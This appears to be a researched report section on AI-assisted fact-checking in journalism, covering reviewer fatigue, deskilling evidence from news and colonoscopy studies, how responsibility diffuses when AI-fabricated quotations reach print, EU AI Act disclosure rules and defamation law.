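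Careful reviewing can exhaust staff. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at the Indian news site Scroll, says staff now go through AI-assisted text with a "fine-tooth comb", including material they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing. This tired them, and Scroll now limits how much of this text they have to review.

These reviewers were tired because they trusted the text less than usual, which is the opposite of automation bias. The danger is that later in the shift, a reviewer who has corrected grammar in thirty summaries may keep looking for clumsy sentences but stop comparing names and figures with the source. Raghu's account gives no error rates, so it can't show whether tired reviewers missed more mistakes.

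Managers may also lack the time to help. In the same article, Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead work on responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, says middle managers were already fully occupied with daily stories when she had to ask them to oversee AI as well.

### Checking under pressure before AI

Deadlines impair judgement even without AI. In Shaw and Nave's second study, a 30-second limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle people attempted without the chatbot. On the puzzles where they could use it, accuracy fell from 51.9% to 38.9%, a similar loss. Some people ran out of time, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer.

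Time pressure affects professionals too. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* cites research in which criminal investigators under time pressure relied more on what they already believed and less on outside information. A reporter could make the same mistake without using AI.

Newsrooms were also short of time before they adopted these tools. The Reuters Institute article describes the extra work of AI as falling on editors who were "already overstretched". This general observation comes from interviews with 20 newsroom leaders and experts, with no figures for how many checks newsrooms had dropped because of staff cuts or faster publishing. Still, this earlier pressure makes a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable. If a newspaper closes its copy desk and buys an AI fact-checking tool in the same year, either change could cause a rise in corrections.

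The effect of accepting an AI verdict also depends on what it replaces. If a reporter used to phone the fire service and now relies on the tool instead, the newsroom has lost an independent check. If staff cuts had already ended those calls, the AI verdict may be the only check the claim gets, and even a mediocre tool could prevent some errors. To measure the tool's effect, a newsroom would need to compare desks that use it with desks that don't but have similar staffing, deadlines and stories.

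## Whether checking skills and habits decline with use

A reporter who has relied on AI verdicts for a year may have lost some of her checking skill and become worse at getting a death toll from a fire service spokesman. She may instead have lost only the habit, and still be as good at it as ever when she does phone. Or the newsroom's norm may have changed, so that her editor no longer expects her to call.

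### How to tell a lost skill from a lost habit

Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after a tool has been doing it. To test for it, researchers would take the tool away from a reporter, give her enough time and a good reason to try, and compare her results with her earlier ones on equally difficult claims. They would also need to test colleagues who had never used the tool, because people get better or worse for other reasons.

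A journalist who has lost the habit of checking would make fewer phone calls and open fewer links in her ordinary work. A formal test could miss this completely, since people try harder when they know they are being tested. If she does well in the test, she still has the skill, even though she rarely checks anything on a normal workday.

To find out whether a newsroom's norm for checking has changed, researchers could record what editors ask before publication, what new staff learn, and what happens to someone who skips a check. If the desk editor used to ask "Who told you?" and now asks "Did you run it through the tool?", the norm has changed, even if every reporter still knows how to check.

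An editor can restore a habit right away by asking reporters to phone to check a claim, but a lost skill takes practice to rebuild. Losing the habit also weakens the skill, because a reporter who stops phoning gets less practice at it.

### Bainbridge's argument about practice

The classic argument for expecting deskilling is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave a human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but watching provides no practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. An experienced operator who has only been watching may therefore be inexperienced again when the system fails.

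Watching is also hard to do well. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reporter could likewise tick a box marked "AI output reviewed" without taking in the output.

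Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most operator training. The first people to monitor such systems had often learned the work by hand, but later generations would not have that experience.

Suppose ten reporters each check 20 claims a week. If an AI tool settles 95% of the claims, each reporter is left with one a week, and it will probably be harder than average. Their relationships with contacts may also weaken. A press officer who used to hear from a reporter every week may be slower to return a call about an explosion.

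The comparison with industry has limits because reporters still phone people and read documents to find stories, which gives them practice in much of what checking requires. They can also often delay publishing a claim. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping a process is simple and cheap. A pilot can't stop in mid-air, but an editor who can't confirm a death toll can leave it out. Bainbridge's paper also doesn't estimate how quickly skills fade.

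### Four weeks of judging news with AI

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, by Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, comes closest to testing this on news. They recruited 105 adults online in Britain and the United States. After 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, 67 remained, who took part in sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4.

In each session, participants first judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot, which could search the web and was told to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

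Accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points when people had the chatbot's help, and those who were wrong at first changed their minds in 81% of conversations. But when people then judged new items without help, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy on fake items fell by 12.9 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed.

A lasting loss of skill should remain when people return two weeks later. Compared with week 0, accuracy at the start of each session, before participants used the chatbot, was 3.4 points higher in week 2 and 6.8 points lower in week 4. Neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for week 4 runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no lasting loss or quite a large one.

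Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue caused at least part of the sharper fall after AI use. People may have been less alert for a few minutes after the chatbot had done the searching, and they were also near the end of a 40-minute session. Fatigue would have lowered their scores in week 0 as well, so it explains the decline only if it got worse over the month. It may have, because the final test had four items in week 0 but six in the later sessions, and the third session was presumably less interesting than the first.

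The two declines differ by 8.5 points, but if the estimates are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −3.5 to 20.5. Because the interval includes zero, the study can't establish that accuracy fell faster after AI use than at the start of the sessions.

The study had no group that did the same tests without AI, as the researchers acknowledge, so people might have got worse anyway. Each person saw only four new items per session, so one extra mistake lowered their score by 25 points. The analysis followed the same 67 people throughout, so dropouts don't explain the decline, but those who stayed may differ from those who left. None of the participants was recruited as a journalist, and judging a picture and its headline is only a small part of what a reporter does to check a story.

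The participants also had good reason to rely on this chatbot, because the researchers had already removed the six items, out of 55, that it got wrong. People's agreement with it, measured by counting key phrases, rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over the month, which is consistent with appropriate reliance on an accurate adviser. Their questioning of it rose from 12.8% to 17.7% and then fell to 15.6%, so it did not decline overall.

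In their written comments, 18 of the 67 participants became more convinced over the month that the AI was teaching them to spot false news. Another 14 seemed to the researchers to be growing dependent on it. These categories are rough, because the paper quotes one participant, who described being "fairly passive", as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

Randomised trials provide evidence of a short-term decline on tasks other than fact-checking. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but they did worse and were more likely to give up once it was taken away. Giving up sooner is more like losing a habit than losing a skill. A reporter affected this way would still know how to find a second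 source but might stop after two unanswered calls.

How much people think for themselves while using AI may also matter. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, particularly if they had done less of their own reasoning. But people who find puzzles hard probably ask for more help, so this doesn't show that the help made them worse.

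### Experienced doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The system marked suspicious growths on the screen, and the centres used it only on some days.

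The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The same 19 doctors, who averaged almost 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 6.0-point fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

These doctors got worse results, but not necessarily because of AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, said the extra work could have lowered detection by itself. He also doubted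 that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which might have helped to test this.

The fall was also concentrated in a few people. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's change could be due to chance. The researchers say rates may have fallen most at the centres where they were highest because unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average even when nothing has changed.

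*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises another, weaker objection, that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two other measures that did not fall significantly, adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced adenomas. But adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of 20%, which is almost the same proportion as the fall in the main result. Detection of advanced adenomas held steady, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

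The results on AI days are a better reason for doubt. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. Something that affected every day, such as the heavier workload or a change in patients, may have lowered detection. Doctors who had come to rely on the markers might also have searched less carefully even when the AI was on.

Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that make a change of habit plausible. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was marking the screen. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they merely expected AI support. Expecting help can't erase a skill, so the second group must have been using theirs less fully. A copy editor who reads a page less closely because software will check it later is doing much the same thing.

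A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

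| Share of examinations that found a growth | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore be temporary. This would only partly reassure a newsroom, because journalists who adopt an AI tool will usually keep using it, like the Polish doctors.

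The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out deskilling either. AI had not helped its experienced doctors, who may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Their true rate in the later phase could plausibly have been between about 23% and 31%. The less experienced doctors had been in the study for nearly two years on average by the final phase, so ordinary learning could have masked some loss of skill caused by AI.

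In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the studies of harm from relying on AI do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. It would be wrong to apply the six-point fall found in Poland to journalists. Looking for growths on a screen resembles looking for signs of manipulation in a photograph, but it is little like persuading a union official to explain where he got his figure.

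People who learn the job with AI may never acquire the skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials and found that trainees and other less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI. The results don't show how well these doctors would later perform without it, which the paper calls the priority for future research. The same is unknown for young reporters whose first newsroom already has an AI fact-checking tool. They have no record of checking facts before they used the tool, so researchers would have to compare them with recruits who had trained without one.

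### What newsroom records show

Newsrooms can measure checking habits, because software can log which links people open and phone systems can log calls. No newsroom seems to have published such figures from before and after it adopted AI fact-checking. Habits may also not have had time to change across many newsrooms, since Sorrentino and colleagues note that few have widely adopted AI verification tools.

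The most detailed usage record comes from the New York Times. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that searched about three million pages the US Justice Department had released on the financier Jeffrey Epstein. From February to mid-June 2026, more than 100 journalists asked the agent 4,500 questions. It returned reports with citations, and the newspaper told reporters to check the findings against the cited documents and add their own reporting.

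Those instructions are evidence of a norm, but the number of questions doesn't show how often anyone opened a document. Nguyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the Times, write that its verification standard worked because most leads failed it. At least 20 of roughly 60 reports on particular subjects contributed to published articles. Reporters may have dropped the others because they weren't supported by the documents or weren't interesting enough to publish.

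A reporter who opened every citation could also miss pages that the agent's search had left out. An example query in the paper excludes pages that another tool had flagged as duplicates. The developers estimate that only 28% of flagged pages were exact duplicates, although many of the rest were similar, such as copies of the same page with different parts blacked out.

Evidence on norms is equally limited. In the Reuters Institute survey of UK journalists, 44% said their main outlet had rules or guidelines on human oversight of AI, but the figure doesn't show what editors ask for on deadline. Journalists who used AI every day were considerably less worried about its effects on matters such as accuracy. They may have become less worried as they got used to it, or journalists who were already less worried may have been more willing to use it.

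The survey also suggests that some AI use is hidden. Story research ranked fourth among the tasks journalists said they used AI for themselves, but eighth among the tasks they had seen their outlet use it for. The researchers suggest that some people may be uncomfortable telling colleagues they use it. If so, they probably think the newsroom still expects them to do this work themselves, but their editors can't easily tell whether they do.

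### Whether freed time goes into harder checks

The opposing view is that AI takes over routine checks and leaves people more time for difficult ones. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on AI to spot growths might spend more effort exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding how to treat a growth. They see this as harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own study as "hypothesis-generating".

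A journalist might let software compare a minister's figures with official tables and use the time saved to find out who paid for the minister's trip. Some of the Dutch journalists Dodds and colleagues interviewed said AI saved them time and left the nuanced and creative work to them. The Epstein project is a more concrete example, because no reporter could have read three million pages, and the agent gave people leads they might never have found. But this was a major investigation at a wealthy newspaper, and the agent did not replace work that reporters used to do, such as making phone calls, because nobody would have read all those pages without it.

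The Reuters Institute survey doesn't support this view among journalists generally. Frequent AI users were more likely than others to think they spent too much time on low-level tasks, and they were no more satisfied with the time they had for complex and creative work. Journalists who didn't use AI at all were the most satisfied. New chores such as writing prompts and checking AI output may have replaced the old ones. But the survey was conducted only once, so it can't rule out that journalists with the most low-level work turned to AI more often.

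How reporters use the time that AI saves probably depends on what managers ask for. At Bergens Tidende, for example, they could use the time saved by AI summaries to make more phone calls or to write more articles. Counting the sources contacted and documents opened for each story would show which they did. If reporters used the time for harder checks, they would keep practising the skills that Bainbridge expected automation to erode.

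## Who answers for an error that an AI check let through

If reporters check less because an AI tool has already given a verdict, someone still has to answer for the errors that reach readers. Suppose a newsroom reported twelve deaths at a chemical plant because a tool rated the figure "true", when two people had died. The reporter relied on the verdict, the desk editor saw the verdict and asked no further questions, and the vendor had built a system that counted copies of one post as separate sources. All three contributed to the error, but they are responsible for it in different ways.

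### Four senses of responsibility

Responsibility can mean having caused the error. The vendor, the reporter, the desk editor and whoever wrote the post all helped to cause it.

Being responsible for an error can also mean having had a duty to catch it. The desk editor had that duty, even though she did not introduce the false number. The vendor probably had no duty to read the story.

Someone also has to explain the error to readers and to the workers' families. That may fall to an editor-in-chief who was on holiday when it happened.

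Legal liability means a court can order someone to pay damages or provide another remedy. The publishing company is usually liable, though a claimant can often sue the reporter too.

A newsroom can settle who must explain an error without settling who should have checked the fact. An editor-in-chief who writes "we take full responsibility" accepts that she must explain the error, but readers may still not know who was supposed to phone the fire service.

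### How responsibility gets lost

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he argued, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He still thought individuals could be held responsible, and wanted to judge each official by what that person did and knew rather than blame whoever is at the top or the whole group.

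Diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to do less because others share the task, can cause a mistake, while the problem of many hands arises after one has happened. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom as another student seemed to have a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. Each condition had only 13 to 26 participants, and none of them had an assigned job. A copy editor who is paid to check names has less reason to assume that someone else will do it.

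A third idea is the responsibility gap. People normally answer for what a machine does because they can control or predict it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be able to control or predict machines that learn, so holding their makers or operators responsible could be unfair. This argument applies less well to AI fact-checks than to machines that act alone, because a reporter still decides whether to publish. She can't predict which verdicts will be wrong, but she knows that some will be. The gap would be wider if a newsroom let an AI agent send alerts that nobody had read.

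The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite outcome, in which people blame someone who had little control. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. A night editor could end up in this position if she is responsible for catching errors but has to approve thirty AI-checked items an hour without seeing the evidence for any of them.

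### The argument that AI checks diffuse accountability

The worry about AI fact-checks combines four premises:

1. People check less carefully when they think someone else has checked or will check.
2. Journalists treat an AI verdict as a check that somebody has already made.
3. The tool can't answer for that check, and its vendor usually won't.
4. Newsrooms often have no record of who relied on the verdict or what else they checked.

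If all four are true, AI checks make people less careful before publication and make it harder to tell afterwards who was at fault.

The bystander experiment supports the idea that people do less when others share a task, but nobody seems to have measured this among journalists using AI. Evidence that people feel a tool takes on part of their responsibility is also weak, since Skitka's flight experiment found only a correlation between that feeling and errors. The fact-checkers interviewed said they did not treat AI output as a finished check.

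A colleague who checks a claim can say whom she phoned, and her editor can question or discipline her. A chatbot can explain its verdict, but the explanation may contain invented details. Newsrooms are also in a weak position to hold vendors responsible for mistakes. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026) describes a study that examined the terms of service for 16 AI tools and drew on interviews with newsroom decision-makers. The study found that most contracts let developers change the terms without notice, and that the imbalance between news organisations and AI developers made it hard to manage risk by contract.

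AI can make errors easier or harder to trace, depending on the newsroom. An AI agent that logs its searches may leave a better record than a reporter who only partly remembers a phone call. But if a reporter pastes a claim into a chatbot on her own phone, her editor may never learn that AI was involved.

### Does it help that the publisher always answers?

One reply to this argument is that the publisher answers for everything it publishes, whichever tools its staff used. It puts its name on the story, corrects it and pays any damages. On this view, the vendor's role doesn't matter to readers.

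It makes sense for the publisher to explain an error, and usually to pay for it, but accepting responsibility afterwards does not necessarily make anyone more careful beforehand. The reporter decides whether to check a claim by phoning, for example, the fire service, and she will do so more often if she has time and expects her editor to ask about it.

Experiments suggest that whether accountability reduces automation bias depends on what people feel answerable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making students accountable for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit. In an earlier experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no clear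 difference. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

A rule that "the editor is responsible" may therefore change little if staff think they will be judged on speed. The hotel-review experiment suggested that harsher penalties may not help either.

### Four published errors

In most newsroom scandals involving AI, including these four, an AI tool produced a quotation, a book title or a whole article, and people failed to check it. Nobody had relied on AI to check anything, though people often cite such scandals as proof that AI fact-checking fails.

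| Error | Review before publication | Who noticed | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times: invented quotation | Required by policy; details not public | A reader | The reporter |
| Chicago Sun-Times: ten invented books | None at the newspaper | Readers | The writer, then also the chief executive |
| Steven Rosenbaum's book: 26 faulty quotations | Five editorial rounds | A journalist | The author |
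| WIRED: fabricated article | An ordinary edit, but no proper fact-check | WIRED staff | WIRED |

In April 2026, the Canada bureau chief of the New York Times used an AI tool to find recent remarks by Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservative Party. In a statement for *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026), the newspaper said the tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like quotations from it. One quotation, in which Poilievre called politicians who had left his party "turncoats", was actually the tool's summary of his views. Watching the video should have exposed the mistake.

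New York Times policy requires editors to review any work that uses generative AI, but an AI-fabricated quotation still appeared in print on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. A reader asked about it on the social network Bluesky the day after publication. The Times corrected the article 16 days later, and told Cyca it took that long because the bureau chief did not use Bluesky regularly.

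The Times replaced the quotation with a real one from an April speech. In its correction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the paper acknowledged that Poilievre had not used the word "turncoats" in that speech and faulted its reporter for not verifying the tool's output. The reporter, a bureau chief, made an error of commission, because she acted on a tool's wrong output. But she had asked the tool to find remarks, not to judge whether a quotation was authentic, so this was not a failed AI fact-check.

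The Sun-Times error involved more parties. On 18 May 2025, the newspaper included a 64-page summer guide that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The freelance writer had used AI for research and not checked the results. He was working for King Features, a syndicator that is owned by the publishing company Hearst and sold the guide to newspapers. *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) reports that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing his work.

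Nobody at the newspaper's owner, Chicago Public Media, reviewed the guide either. A spokesman told 404 Media that the company had wrongly assumed the syndicator would have an editorial process (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). The circulation department, not the newsroom, had bought the guide. Chief executive Melissa Bell had quickly approved continuing such deals. She later counted that decision as one of five human mistakes behind the error, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. In a passage quoted in Telander's *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism*, she wrote that she had not wanted to give up revenue.

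King Features said the writer had broken its strict policy against AI-created content and ended its relationship with him. He called himself "completely at fault". The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the same guide, and its publisher said the newsroom had no part in producing it. Bell gave a broader account in her apology, which Belshaw quotes in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*. She wrote that people, not AI, had submitted the stories and put them in print.

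This is the clearest example of diffusion of responsibility among the four. The Sun-Times relied on a check it assumed another company had made. But it trusted a syndicator's reputation, not an AI verdict, so newsrooms can evidently lose track of who is checking even when they don't use AI fact-checking tools.

The case also gives some support to the view that publishers are more careful when they are responsible for errors. The Sun-Times removed the guide from its digital edition, reported further errors in it, and changed its rules so that its standards team and newsroom editors review licensed material. It took these steps only after the guide had been published and readers had made the error widely known.

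### More reviewers, or none of the right kind

Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* had far more review. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgements. Five days after publication in May 2026, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of one quotation. Eventually, 26 quotations failed scrutiny, including one attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher that she had never said.

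Rosenbaum writes that the editing process caught obvious AI errors, such as web addresses that led nowhere, but missed some that read smoothly. If each of the five rounds had independently caught half of the faulty quotations, only one in 32 would have survived, so the draft would have needed about 830 of them to leave 26. If each round had caught a fifth, the draft would have needed about 80. It is more likely that most reviewers seldom compared quotations with their sources, or that some errors entered late. Rosenbaum says that AI altered quotations during editing. If so, some reviewers never saw the faulty versions.

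He accepts that he should have caught the errors, but he also asks whether AI companies tolerate invented answers because charming answers are good for business. A company can help cause an error that the author still had a duty to catch. This is one person's account, about a book rather than a news story, and he has an interest in how readers judge him. He has since corrected the Swisher quotation in a new edition and confirmed it with her.

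On 7 May 2025, the technology magazine WIRED ran an article by a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard, and it later published an account of its own failure. The writer had accepted edits promptly and amiably, according to that account, which is quoted in *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer* (Roush, 2025). The article got neither the proper fact-check nor the edit by a more senior editor that WIRED said first-time contributors should generally get.

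Staff became suspicious when the writer could not provide the details needed for payment. Press Gazette reports that an editor then ran the article through two AI detectors, and both concluded that a person had probably written it. Both were wrong, but their errors did not let the article through, because WIRED had already published it. Staff did not accept the results and looked more closely at the details. The head of research investigated, and WIRED retracted the article.

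If the editor had used the detectors before publication, their agreement might have reassured her, but it would not have shown whether the people in the article existed. WIRED blamed its own process, and the steps it said it had skipped would have addressed that question directly.

### Why wrong verdicts rarely appear in these cases

Press Gazette keeps a list of AI mistakes in journalism, *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026). The cases described in its April 2026 version mostly involve fake authors, invented experts and AI-written text, and none clearly began with a journalist believing a wrong AI verdict.

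That is only weak evidence that wrong verdicts do little harm. Readers can search for a book and find that it doesn't exist, but they can't see that a detector rated a picture "authentic" before an editor published it. Even if the picture turns out to be fake, the newsroom may describe the mistake as an ordinary verification failure. Readers also never see the true stories that editors wrongly drop.

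Newsrooms may also not yet trust these tools enough for such errors to be common. Axios, a US news company, has been testing whether its copy-editing assistant can check facts. Eileen O'Reilly, its head of standards, says in CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) that the assistant is improving but still misses errors and sometimes flags correct facts as wrong.

### Who takes the blame

The person closest to the AI tool often bears the heaviest consequences. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article that quoted a software engineer saying things he had never said. According to 404 Media, the reporter said he had been ill and rushing, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of a blog post as a direct quotation. He took full responsibility and said his co-author had no part in the error. Ars Technica dismissed him, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica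 Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

Ars Technica's editor wrote in *Editor's Note* (2026) that the site had a written policy on AI and had covered the risks of over-relying on it for years. Neither a policy nor experience guarantees care. CJR reports that 15 of the 53 posts in the newsletter of Peter Vandermeersch, a veteran journalist at the publisher Mediahuis, contained AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations.

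Cyca argues that publications treat freelancers more harshly than powerful staff. King Features dropped the writer of the reading list, and the Times stopped working with a book reviewer whose AI tool had inserted passages from a Guardian review. Cyca contrasts this with the Times's milder treatment of its bureau chief, and writes that dismissing a freelancer lets a publication appear strict without examining its own procedures. Not every case fits this pattern, since the Ars Technica reporter was on staff. The cases also differ in severity, and employers may discipline people without announcing it.

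Some editors take the blame themselves. When the Mississippi Free Press found that it had published an AI-written column by a fake author, its opinion editor told readers "the mistake was mine". The Australian site Crikey removed articles by a contributor who had used ChatGPT against its rules, but its editor admitted that nobody had sent the contributor the rules beforehand.

A case at The Sacramento Bee comes closest to a moral crumple zone. The paper's owner, McClatchy, uses an AI tool to rewrite reporters' stories for different audiences, and has told staff that the tool does not add, change or invent facts. In April 2026, one rewritten story mixed up the accounts of different women who had accused a politician of sexual misconduct, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The original reporters had reviewed the new version, as company policy required, and missed the mistake.

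An editor removed the sentence, but the newspaper published no correction. A McClatchy executive said journalists had reviewed the article and "confirmed it was factual", and described the later change as a matter of clarity. The company cited the reporters' review in its defence, although it had chosen the tool and they had not introduced the error. As at Bergens Tidende, the reporters were checking an AI version of their own reporting. Their review let the mistake through even though, unlike a night editor who sees only a score, they had the knowledge to catch it.

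The label fits the other cases less well. The Times bureau chief chose to use the tool and had a link to the video. The writer of the reading list also chose to use AI, but he took most of the immediate blame even though a syndicator and a newspaper contributed to the failure by not checking his work.

Editors at the technology site CNET expanded and edited 77 financial explainers drafted by an in-house AI tool. After an outside complaint, an audit led CNET to correct 41 of them. Many of the corrections were minor, but the editors had missed many errors. Editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo said CNET would resume using the tool once it was confident that both the tool and the site's editorial processes would prevent errors.

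### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that publish text to inform the public about matters of public interest to disclose when AI has generated or altered it. A news publisher is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control, and if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

This duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to the Reuters Institute. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed giving some makers of AI systems more time to add machine-readable marks to their output, but the proposal did not cover publishers' duty to disclose AI text. Breaking the rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

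The exemption lets a publisher take responsibility for AI-written text instead of telling readers that AI wrote it. This makes more sense if editors check the text as they would a colleague's work than if someone skims it and clicks "approve". Because reporters reviewed the Sacramento Bee's rewritten story and the newspaper was responsible for it, the story would probably have qualified for the exemption if the Act had applied, and the error would still have reached readers.

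Veronika Macurova Krizova, a lawyer who leads work on responsible AI at the public broadcaster Czech Television, doubts how well the exemption will work. She took part in the working groups for the EU's code of practice on labelling AI content. She told the Reuters Institute that "it is very easy not to open the citation snippets", and just as easy to go a step further and end up with an almost finished article. An editor who did this might truthfully say she had read the text, even though she had checked none of it against a source.

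A stricter definition of review would also have drawbacks. If every sentence needed a fresh check against its source, editors would struggle to use AI for routine summaries, and some publishers might label everything. Readers could then no longer tell a carefully checked AI summary from one that nobody had read.

Article 50 mostly does not cover AI fact-checks. A reporter who writes a story herself and uses a tool only to judge whether a claim is true has not published AI-generated text, but the rule may apply if she pastes the tool's explanation into the story. Deepfakes fall under a separate disclosure duty, which has no equivalent exemption for editorial review. None of these provisions determines who is responsible for a false statement.

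### Defamation and reliance on a tool

Defamation law covers false statements only if they damage someone's reputation. A wrong death toll that accuses nobody would rarely lead to a claim, but a false statement that the plant's manager had ignored a safety warning might.

In the United States, the result depends partly on who is suing. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Failing to investigate does not by itself prove recklessness. The official must show that the publisher had serious doubts, which a court may infer if there were obvious reasons for them. A journalist who sincerely believed an AI verdict might therefore have a defence against a public official, even if she had been careless. That defence would be weaker if her newsroom had warned her that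 the tool produces fabricated accusations.

Private individuals generally need to prove only negligence, so a court would ask whether a reasonably careful journalist would have relied on the tool for this kind of claim. Relying on a database that had matched official records for years looks more defensible than relying on a chatbot's unsourced claim that a named person committed a crime.

Many American courts also protect newspapers that republish a report from a reputable news agency if they had no reason to doubt it. A publisher that relied on an established AI tool would have a weak argument for similar treatment, because a news agency employs people to verify its reports and takes responsibility for them, while chatbots come with warnings that they make mistakes.

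The best-known case on AI and defamation involves a journalist who checked the AI's answer. In 2023 Fred Riehl, editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit. ChatGPT's answer falsely stated that a radio host, Mark Walters, was accused of embezzling money. Riehl soon found that this was false and published nothing. Walters sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker.

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because ChatGPT gave warnings and he had reason to doubt the output. The court also found no proof of negligence or of the more serious fault that a public figure must show, and no damages that Walters could recover.

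The court did not decide whether a newspaper would be liable for publishing such an output. But if warnings about errors help to protect the vendor, a claimant suing a newspaper could cite the same warnings to argue that the journalist should have checked. One state trial court's decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and another vendor might make stronger promises about accuracy.

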